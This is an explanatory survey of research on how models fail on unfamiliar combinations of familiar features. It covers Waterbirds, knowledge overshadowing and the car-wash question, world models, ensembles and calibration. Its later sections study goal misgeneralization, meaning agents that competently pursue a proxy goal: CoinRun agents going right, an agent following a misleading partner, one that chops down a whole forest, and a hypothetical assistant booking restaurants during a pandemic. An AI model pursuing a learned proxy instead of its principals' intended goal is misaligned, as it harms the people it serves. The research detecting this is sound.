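*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sequences of simple operations on a string of letters, such as sorting it or keeping only its vowels. A model receives the names of the operations and a string, and has to produce the result. "Direct" models were trained on final answers only, while "step-by-step" models were also trained on every intermediate result.

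Direct models seemed to generalize well on some tests and failed completely on others, depending on whether a new sequence did the same thing as one in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues call this relationship *composition equivalence*. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same answer as taking the letter first and then sorting it. A direct model can succeed on the second sequence by reusing what it learned from the first. Direct models got 4% right when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% right when all of them did.

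The result depends on finding every equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues normally treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same answer for at least 1% of strings. When they required agreement on 95%, accuracy on the supposedly new sequences was 84%, because many partial equivalents remained in the training data. In a second dataset, each operation was a random lookup table and no two sequences were equivalent. Direct models scored 0% on this dataset, even on sequences of two operations, while step-by-step models were almost perfect.

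The study also measured *module coverage*, or how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours that each operation has in testing. For sequences of k operations,

- D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j), and
- D_pair = KL(test distribution of neighbouring pairs ‖ training distribution of neighbouring pairs).

D_pos measures the shift in the marginal distribution at each position. D_pair can also detect new pairings of common operations. For both kinds of model, accuracy fell steadily as D_pos rose. The effect of D_pair depended on the dataset. With lookup tables, accuracy fell only in extreme cases where pairs were missing from training, which is some evidence that complete absence matters more than rarity. With the string operations, accuracy fell more readily, probably because equivalent sequences lead models to learn shortcuts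 that work only for familiar arrangements.

Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect of equivalence after fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of short programs from a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about those. Programs that do the same job may also share other things, such as typical inputs and outputs.

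### Using the theory to filter alarms

Ordinary networks can fail on a new combination even when it is in the hull of the training combinations, so being in the hull is not enough reason to ignore an alarm. In Waterbirds, each of the four groups is in the hull of the other three, but ordinary training averaged 43% on the worst group when one was missing. Ignoring alarms for combinations in the hull would have meant dismissing every alarm about the waterbirds on land. In the COGS experiment, the new pairing of phrase type and role was in the hull from the start, since simple noun phrases already appeared as both subjects and objects. Accuracy was 2% in the first row of the table and 92% in the last, so the hull can't explain the difference.

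The hull is more useful when a combination falls outside it. The training data then don't determine the answer, even under a generous assumption, which is a good reason to keep the alarm. The model may still be right, for instance because pretraining supplied the missing information, but showing this takes separate evidence.

For combinations inside the hull, the best evidence comes from removing a seen combination and retraining, as in the direct test of detectors, then measuring the model's accuracy on the removed examples. The combination must still be inside the hull of the remaining data, and the test should cover several combinations. Mahajan and colleagues' experiments of this kind show that accuracy depends heavily on the training method, so the alarm may be safe to ignore for one model but not for another trained without the same images.

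A few successes are weak evidence that a model will handle other unfamiliar combinations. If it passes on 20 combinations out of 20, it could still fail on as many as 14% of all such combinations, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes the 20 are typical of the combinations that are really missing, and they may not be, because combinations are often missing for a reason. For example, ducks rarely sit in trees, and the few that do may look different from other ducks.

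The number of examples behind each step also matters. The prediction for waterbirds on land draws on three groups, one of which has only 184 images. In the larger bird example, all seven predictions that cross between the clusters depend on the pictures of ducks in forests. If there are only five such pictures, all of the same duck, being in the hull is very weak evidence that the model will handle those seven combinations. Long chains also make predictions less reliable. In a ten-by-ten table with 19 seen pairs arranged like a staircase, the prediction for the furthest missing pair adds and subtracts all 19, so their errors accumulate. A filter should therefore count a combination as seen only if it has a reasonable number of varied examples, and should be more cautious when the shortest chain is long.

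The share of all possible pairs seen in training is a cruder guide, but it needs no theory. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, networks that had seen more than three quarters of the pairs were usually over 90% accurate on the rest, which still allows up to one error in ten. An online shop may be able to ignore a new combination of shoe material and shoe type at that error rate, because a wrong label does little harm.

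A new combination can also be harmless because it is equivalent to something the model already knows, as when sorting and taking the most frequent letter give the same result in either order. This is easy to check for short programs by running both on many inputs and comparing the outputs. Only close agreement should justify dismissing an alarm. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on 1% of strings, because they wanted to remove every possible shortcut, but a model that relied on such a match could be wrong on the other 99%.

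## Why models can be confident and wrong on new combinations

Low confidence is the cheapest warning a classifier can give, but it misses many of the errors that unfamiliar combinations cause. The reason is easiest to see in a classifier that adds up evidence. Let positive numbers favour "waterbird" and negative numbers favour "landbird", so that the confidence in the winning label is

1 / (1 + exp(−|total|)).

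Suppose that in a picture of a waterbird on land, the bird's shape contributes +2 to the classifier's score and the background contributes −5. The total is −3, so the classifier predicts "landbird" with 95% confidence.

| Image | Shape | Background | Total | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical landbird on land | −2 | −5 | −7 | Landbird | 99.9% |
| Waterbird on land | +2 | −5 | −3 | Landbird | 95% |
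| Waterbird on land, clearer shape | +5 | −5 | 0 | Tie | 50% |
| Waterbird on land, very clear shape | +8 | −5 | +3 | Waterbird | 95% |

With this background, confidence drops below 80% only if the shape evidence is between about 3.6 and 6.4, so the conflict shows up in the confidence only when the two cues are about equally strong.

A strict threshold might catch the second image, because 95% is lower than 99.9%, but it would also flag familiar images with the same total. For example, a landbird half hidden by leaves in a dim forest might get 0 from its shape and −3 from the background, which also adds up to −3. The total doesn't show whether the evidence was weak or conflicting. A detector that could read the two contributions separately could detect the conflict from their opposite signs, but most networks don't keep the contributions separate.

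In the best-known illustration, from 2018, Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona showed that a commercial image tagger recognised cows in pastures but missed a cow on a beach, while tagging the water and sand with high confidence. In their main experiment, classifiers made many more errors on wildlife camera images from locations absent from training. A new location also changes the lighting and viewing angle, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of a new pairing of animal and background. The Waterbirds experiment described earlier does this better, because Mahajan and colleagues removed only the waterbirds on land from training. Accuracy on the worst group then fell sharply.

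### When one condition in a prompt overrides another

Language models make a similar mistake with prompts that contain several conditions. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines knowledge overshadowing as the case where

p(answer | A, B) ≈ p(answer | A),

so that condition B has almost no effect. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, also put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding it alive when the question was short, but 50% when the question included the usual list of the box's contents.

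To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained language models from scratch on artificial sentences. The sentences came in two groups that shared most of their words but had different endings, depending on one short phrase. The common group outnumbered the rare one by a factor P, from 2 to 100. They then measured how often a model gave the common ending after the rare phrase, relative to how often it gave it after the common phrase. This rate R followed

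R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants. It also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the logarithm of the sentence's length relative to the distinguishing phrase. The fitted curves predicted error rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%. The rare sentences were also in the training data, so the experiment covers rare combinations, not missing ones. The finding that larger models do worse comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

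Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to compare the model's predictions with and without the neglected words. If X is the prompt and X′ is the same prompt with those words masked, they score each plausible next word y by

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′).

This is the logarithm of a combination ratio between the answer and the masked words, given the rest of the prompt. It favours answers that the rare condition makes more likely. On NQ-Swap, a test in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 8.5% to 26.8%, but most answers were still wrong.

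### Tests on models from 2026

In February 2026, the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread on social media. Many language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used the question to measure how models weigh the distance against the need to bring the car. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" in seven open-weight models. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

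The two curves had nearly the same shape in every model, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Needing the car lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount within each model, from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. This pattern resembles the additive classifier above, with distance in place of the background. If the models had treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, the car-wash curve would have stayed on the "drive" side at every distance.

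Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the 100-metre question. Their average log-odds ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, or 90% to over 99.99% confidence. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but only because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its log-odds for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away were +0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to give the right answer. The combination of short distances and car washes is probably unfamiliar to the models, but the study doesn't measure how often they saw the two together in training.

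Correct answers can be misleading too. A model might recommend driving because it has detected that the car must be there, or because it usually picks the more cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, such as changing the object someone has to move from a couch to a lamp. The table shows how often some of the ten models tested chose the right action.

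| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question with a constraint correctly, but it also applied the constraint in 18% of cases where there was none. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. On average, the models did worst on questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. Their average accuracy on these was 73%, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint, and GPT-5.4 got 47% right. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on its own questions with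 hidden physical constraints.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination that is probably rarer still: a question with the form of a famous riddle but a literal answer. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the real ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had invented a trick.

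Fascendini and colleagues found that the better the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more often they solved the original and the less often they solved the altered version. Extended reasoning was switched off in all nine models, so the result may not apply to models that work through a question before answering. The result also concerns only accuracy, not how confident the models were.

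Some models may contain the information they fail to use. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open-weight models. The classifiers identified whether a constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. These figures may be too high because a classifier could partly rely on differences in wording. The prompts come from an earlier benchmark, and *The Model Says Walk* reports that the two versions of a question in that benchmark differ in length by about ten words on average.

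In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took activations from a prompt that states the constraint and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that only implies it. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the log-odds by 6.4 toward the right answer, enough to turn odds of 20 to 1 against it into 30 to 1 in favour. The same insertion barely affected prompts without a constraint. It had no useful effect in GPT-OSS-20B, so a method that fixes one model may not help another.

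### Why the training data allow it

A problem is underspecified when many different models fit the training data equally well, as happens when bird and background always match in training. In the additive classifier, shape and background could contribute 2 and 5, 5 and 2, or 7 and 0, and all three models would fit equally well. For a waterbird on land, however, their totals are −3, +3 and +7. Holding back some training images for validation doesn't help choose between the models, because bird and background match in those images too.

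The same thing can happen to a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if an agent takes a given action. A planner can use it to try out actions before performing any. Researchers often train world models on recordings of an expert. If the expert always takes the same action π(z) in state z, then a model that ignores the action it receives and predicts

T(z, π(z)),

the result of the expert's usual action, makes no errors on the training data. It fails as soon as a planner asks about any other action with a different effect, even if both the state and the action are common in the recordings.

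*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested world models on such pairs. In Push-T, one of its four base tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, the expert recordings nearly always show it moving closer. In a variant called Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, so it needs familiar movements in places where the expert rarely made them. Nam and colleagues created eight such variants and trained models only on the base tasks.

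They first checked each factor separately, such as the agent's position or the block's angle. For every factor, at least 95% of the values in a variant had to be typical of the base task. They then estimated how much the full combinations overlapped. They combined the action and the state into one list of 4 to 33 numbers, fitted a smooth density to the training examples and set a density threshold that 99% of those examples exceed. The overlap is the share of a variant's examples above the threshold.

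This estimate probably makes the variants look less familiar than they are. The threshold comes from the same examples that define the density, and each of those lies at the centre of its own small peak. New examples have no peak of their own, even if they come from the base task, and the bias grows with the number of dimensions. Measuring the overlap for new recordings of the base task would show how large the bias is.

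The table gives planning success for two of the base tasks and some of their variants. LeWM and SMWM learn from images, while the third model receives the true positions and angles. The last column shows how the third model's prediction error changed relative to the base task.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | Given true state | Error, given true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push-T** | 85% | 85% | 93% | 1 |
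| Avoid-T (no contact) | 27% | 85% | 100% | 1.2 times |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46% | 32% | 71% | 476 times |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27% | 70% | 74% | 1 |
| Avoid-Peg (no contact) | 28% | 74% | 92% | 1.5 times |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6% | 24% | 17% | 54 times |

When given the true state, the model planned well in variants without contact and worse in variants with it. This makes sense if its predictions are roughly additive, because a movement in free space has the same effect wherever the agent is, while the effect of a movement during contact depends on the exact positions of the agent and the object.

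LeWM's failure on Avoid-T must have another cause, since its prediction error there rose by only 40%. SMWM has nearly the same design but also learns to infer each action from the images before and after it. Its performance didn't drop on Avoid-T, which suggests this extra task helps it keep track of what actions do, although the task didn't help on Stack-T.

The error ratios can mislead because the models' errors on the base task differ widely. Of the models given the true state, two had errors that rose about a thousandfold on another contact variant, Cube-Diagonal, while a third model's error fell by 42%. But the third model's error on the base task was already about a thousand times larger than the others'. Nam and colleagues also didn't train any models on the variants, so part of the drop in planning success may reflect harder tasks rather than unfamiliar combinations.

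Another experiment supports the idea that the models partly ignore actions. Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in states where the expert's behaviour was most predictable.

Their proposed remedy is theoretical and they haven't tested it. Suppose each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, as the position of an untouched block depends on where it was and not on the agent. If training covers every combination of those few inputs that occurs in use, and the model has learned each part k with an error of at most εₖ, then

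total error ≤ √(Σₖ εₖ²),

even when the full combination is new. A check could then look for gaps in small groups of inputs, not in all 33 numbers at once. The result assumes that the model has correctly learned which inputs matter and can tell free movement from contact, which is the difficult part. It also offers little help when an outcome depends on many inputs together.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

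Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can reveal an unfamiliar combination, but only if the networks have learned different rules. For a waterbird on land, a network that relies on shape might give "waterbird" a probability of 98%, while one that relies on the background gives it 2%. The average is 50%, so the ensemble is uncertain even though each network is confident.

Researchers usually get several models by training the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights. But if one cue is easier to learn, all of these networks may rely on it. Take a linear classifier whose shape input is +1 or −1 and whose background input is +1.58 or −1.58, with the two always having the same sign in training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so weights that start near zero grow in the ratio 1 to 1.58. Each cue contributes its weight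 times its input, so the contributions are in the ratio 1 to 2.5. When they total 7, shape contributes 2 and background 5, as in the opening example.

We can train ten of these classifiers from different random weights of about 0.1, stopping each when its total for matching images reaches 7. Training pushes all ten in the same direction, and the small initial differences remain. Their totals for a waterbird on land are about −3, give or take 0.2. All ten classify the bird as a landbird with roughly 95% confidence, so the alarm doesn't go off, and adding more classifiers of the same kind wouldn't change this.

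The car-wash results show that separately trained models can make the same mistake. The six models that preferred walking came from two developers and varied widely in size. An alarm that relied on disagreement among them would have missed the error.

Another approach is to train models to disagree. In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains a network with several output heads that must all fit the labelled data. On a second, unlabelled set of images, it also minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions. Suppose these images show two kinds of bird on two kinds of background, with all four pairings equally common, so that half are mismatched. If both heads use the background, their predictions are identical and the mutual information is 1 bit, but if one uses the background and the other the bird, it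 is 0. The method therefore favours the second solution, and a person can then label a few images to see which head is right.

This works only if the unlabelled images include the new combination. If every waterbird in them is on water, nothing trains the heads to separate bird from background. The heads may also learn to disagree about something else, such as the brightness of the image, so some alarms will come from differences that don't matter. And when models have been trained to disagree, a disagreement shows that the training data fit more than one answer, not that the model in use is wrong.

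For world models, a signal that takes less compute is how much one model's predictions vary when it is run several times with different random noise. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and measured this variation for the same past and action. After they adjusted for how much the scene was moving, variation had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with prediction quality on 9,000 test sequences, so predictions that varied more tended to be worse. Errors clustered where training data were sparse.

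This differs from disagreement between separately trained models. If a world model has learned to ignore the action, all its runs can predict the same wrong future. Hansen and Wang test for that failure separately by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error increases. They also don't distinguish rare combinations from rare single values.

They then used a related signal to choose which new data to collect on ten unseen tasks. The signal measures how much a predicted scene changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again. Collecting 50 recordings per task this way raised the average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325. Recordings of experts raised it to 0.362, while recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228, so more data didn't help unless it covered useful situations.

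### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is calibrated if it is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Because this is an average, a calibrated classifier can still be wrong on every example in a small group. In the original Waterbirds training data, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. A classifier that looks only at the background and always reports 95% confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated on those data, yet it gets every mismatched bird wrong. On the test set, where half the birds are mismatched, it is right half the time.

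The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's totals by one number T, chosen on familiar validation data. With T = 2, the total for the waterbird on land goes from −3 to −1.5, and the confidence in "landbird" falls from 95% to 82%. But no positive T changes which label the classifier picks. In a two-label problem, it doesn't change how images rank by confidence either, so it doesn't improve a detector that uses that ranking.

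Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested calibration on new kinds of familiar classes. They trained a classifier to recognise gender from photographs of people aged 18 to 59. Among predictions with at least 99% confidence, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong on people outside that age range as on people within it. They ran similar tests with unseen breeds of cats and dogs and unseen kinds of animals. Temperature scaling, ensembles and the other methods they tried all reduced confident errors, and an ensemble of ten calibrated networks did best overall.

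These tests used new values, such as unseen ages, so they are only indirect evidence about new pairings of familiar values. Networks trained from different starting weights may disagree more readily about an unseen breed than about a waterbird on land, because an unseen breed doesn't necessarily make an easy cue conflict with a harder one.

Tests on corrupted images provide even weaker evidence for this purpose. Li and Hoiem describe concurrent work by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, who also found ensembles most effective, but on artificially distorted images and images from unrelated sources. Blur or noise weakens both the bird and background cues, which tends to bring the total closer to zero. In a new combination, both cues can be clear, and the stronger one determines the prediction.

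Li and Hoiem's measure of confident errors could be applied to new combinations. In the three-network comparison described earlier, it would be the error rate among answers with at least 99% confidence, measured for the network that never saw the pair and for the one that did. If the rate is much higher for the network that never saw the pair, confidence isn't a safe reason to accept the model's answers on that pair.

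## When an agent has learned the wrong goal

An agent that relies on the wrong cue can stay competent in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) illustrates how this differs from a loss of competence. In one example, an agent moves through a 3D world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, a partner that visited the spheres in the right order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, doing far worse than an agent that moved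 at random.

The reward was specified correctly, because the agent earned it in training only for visiting the correct sphere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction, using "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal developers or users give a model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing some goal and one in which it is following a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward but, on average, its paths are more probable under the goal explanation. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for one that got stuck. The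 calculation is impractical in larger environments. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would make it do so.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

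Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels. A simple script that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

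Varying the coin's position more in training greatly reduced the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels led to a large improvement, and higher percentages helped more. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins throughout the level. This is more surprising, because the agent had never trained with a coin in the left or middle of a level. A little variation isn't always enough, though. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large.

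"Go right" may not fully describe what the agent learned. The training method, PPO, trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned "go right" and the critic "be at the wall", so at least three goals, including getting the coin, fit the training levels.

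### Does the failure involve an unfamiliar combination?

The argument that links goal misgeneralization to unfamiliar combinations has four steps:

1. Two cues coincide in training.
2. The agent follows the wrong one.
3. Deployment separates them.
4. The situation that separates them is an unfamiliar combination, so a check for such combinations could give a warning.

Something close to the first step is always necessary, because pursuing a proxy goal has to earn a high reward in training. But the match between the proxy and the intended goal can be imperfect. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels where keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

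The second step is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more in a similar maze. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. The agents' choices in new situations were also fairly consistent. After giving each object a single score, Brown and Young could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. They could also predict much of this behaviour from the agents' training history, using a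 simple model of how the value of each feature grows during training. So an agent's choice of cue is partly predictable, at least in small mazes.

The third step can occur without harm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. Suppose a simulated mouse has learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. If the cheese is instead on the only path to that corner, the mouse gets it anyway, even though its position is unfamiliar.

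The fourth step fails most often, as these examples show.

| Example | What training had in common | What changed | Unfamiliar combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | Yes |
| Wolves and huskies | Wolves always on snow | Huskies on snow | Yes |
| Following a partner | Partner always right | Partner leads to penalties | Yes, if past reward is a feature |
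| CoinRun | Coin always at the end wall | Coin elsewhere | Depends on the features |
| Yellow line | Target always yellow and a line | Yellow gem, red line | No |
| Monsters and shields | Monsters nearly always present | No monsters left | No |
| Chopping trees | Plenty of trees | Few trees left | No |
| Arithmetic questions | Always two unknowns | No unknowns | No |
| Restaurant bookings | No pandemic | A pandemic | No |

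The clearest example is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese on a dish, where the mouse should find the cheese but may learn to find the dish. If the two can appear together anywhere in the maze during training, every position is familiar for each of them, and only their being in different positions is new. This matches the earlier example of A and B, with maze squares in place of 0 and 1. The wolves and huskies example comes from an image classifier that learned to detect snow. In the partner example, the agent could incur penalties when alone, but following the partner in training never led to one.

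CoinRun's test levels are an unfamiliar combination of familiar features only if the features are chosen suitably. If they record whether the coin and the end wall are in view, the test levels contain a new pairing of two familiar values. But if they include the coin's position in the level, a coin in the middle is a new value.

The yellow line case seems to fit, but no gem and no red target appeared in training, so both test objects have a new value. The last four rows, all from Shah and colleagues, involve a single value that was rare or absent in training. For example, one agent learned to collect shields because its training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, when it should have been collecting apples. Another became so good at chopping trees that it wiped out the forest. After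 ten examples with exactly two unknown variables, the language model Gopher responded "What's 6?" to a sum with no unknowns. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, so a new value doesn't always cause a failure. In the restaurant case, which is hypothetical, a scheduling assistant keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) similarly distinguishes cases where correlated features stop occurring together from cases where a feature never occurred in training. Only the first type requires a check for combinations, since a monitor of single features can in principle detect the second. The table doesn't show how common each type is, because researchers designed many of the examples to produce the failure.

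### Why an alarm can't identify the right goal

Shah and colleagues' simplest example does not use a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 or 0), and looks for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. The table shows the two sets of training options, with an extra choice added to distinguish her goal from the assistant's.

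| Options | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | | | | | |
| Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| **Second choice** | | | | | |
| Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Alternative | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Alternative | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
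| **New choice** | | | | | |
| Non-stop by day | 5 | 0 | No | −5 | 5 |
| Non-stop by night | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights pick Alice's flight in training, but they disagree on the new choice. The training options included non-stop flights and daytime flights, but no flight that was both. With more data of this kind, a check for unfamiliar pairs would flag the non-stop daytime flight. The flag would correctly indicate that Alice's past choices may not be enough to predict the new one, but not whether she likes flying at night, so someone would have to ask her.

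The alarm also doesn't show which goal the assistant has learned. An assistant with exactly Alice's weights would set it off too, because the check only compares the flight with the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity" and shows that training on ambiguous data may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

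An agent that can't resolve the ambiguity itself could still ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that time step. They compared methods of deciding when to ask by how often the agent got the coin when it had help on a given share of time steps.

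Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about what to do. PPO agents assign a probability to every possible action, calculated from logits as in a classifier. The agent asked for help in one of these cases:

- its most probable action had a low probability
- its highest logit was low
- the action it had sampled had a low probability
- the action it had sampled had a low logit
- the probabilities had a high entropy, meaning that they were spread over many actions

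The thresholds came from the agent's behaviour in training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, it asked for help on about 20% of steps.

All five methods did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. This is what one would expect from an agent following "go right", since it can keep going right when it passes a coin and runs out of good options only at the wall. By then, the expert has to lead it all the way back to the coin.

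Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. They applied it separately to the raw game images and to the internal features from the agent's second-to-last layer. With raw images it barely beat the uncertainty methods, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. With internal features it did clearly better, but the agent asked for help throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

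Asking the expert for help at random did significantly better than the uncertainty methods and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests bring in the expert early, before the agent has passed the coin. So in this test, a method can earn a high reward through well-timed help without detecting anything unusual.

To find out how much better a method could do, they trained two helpers on the test levels, which a real system couldn't do. At every step, each helper chose between the agent's action and the expert's.

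| Input to the helper | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers did much better than random requests, and better than the expert playing alone. The one with game images consistently made requests when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The one with internal features made requests near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels happened to be, instead of tracking the coin.

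### Where a detector has to look

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The agent never needed to recognise it, since moving right was enough. If they are correct, no detector that uses only those features can detect a misplaced coin. Feature-based detectors for images have the same limit.

The evidence for this is indirect. Ledges predicted the coin well, so training would have done little to make the second helper use other signs of it, even if the features contained some. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image influenced the critic of their CoinRun agent, and the end wall stood out "at least as much as the coin", which suggests the coin had some influence. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the agent's features whether a coin is in view. Earlier layers may also contain information that the second-to-last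 layer has lost.

In either case, a detector should look at the scene using features that don't depend on what the agent found useful. The raw image isn't enough if the important object is tiny. One option is a separate object detector that records whether the coin and the end wall are in view. In training, coins were common and so were scenes without the wall, but a coin never appeared without the wall beside it. A detector that counted how often each combination occurred in training would therefore raise an alarm as soon as a misplaced coin came into view. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this kind of check.

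Developers usually know which feature earns the reward, even though nobody knows in advance which proxy the agent will learn. They can pair that feature with every other one and watch only those pairs. With 50 features, this gives 49 pairs instead of 1,225.

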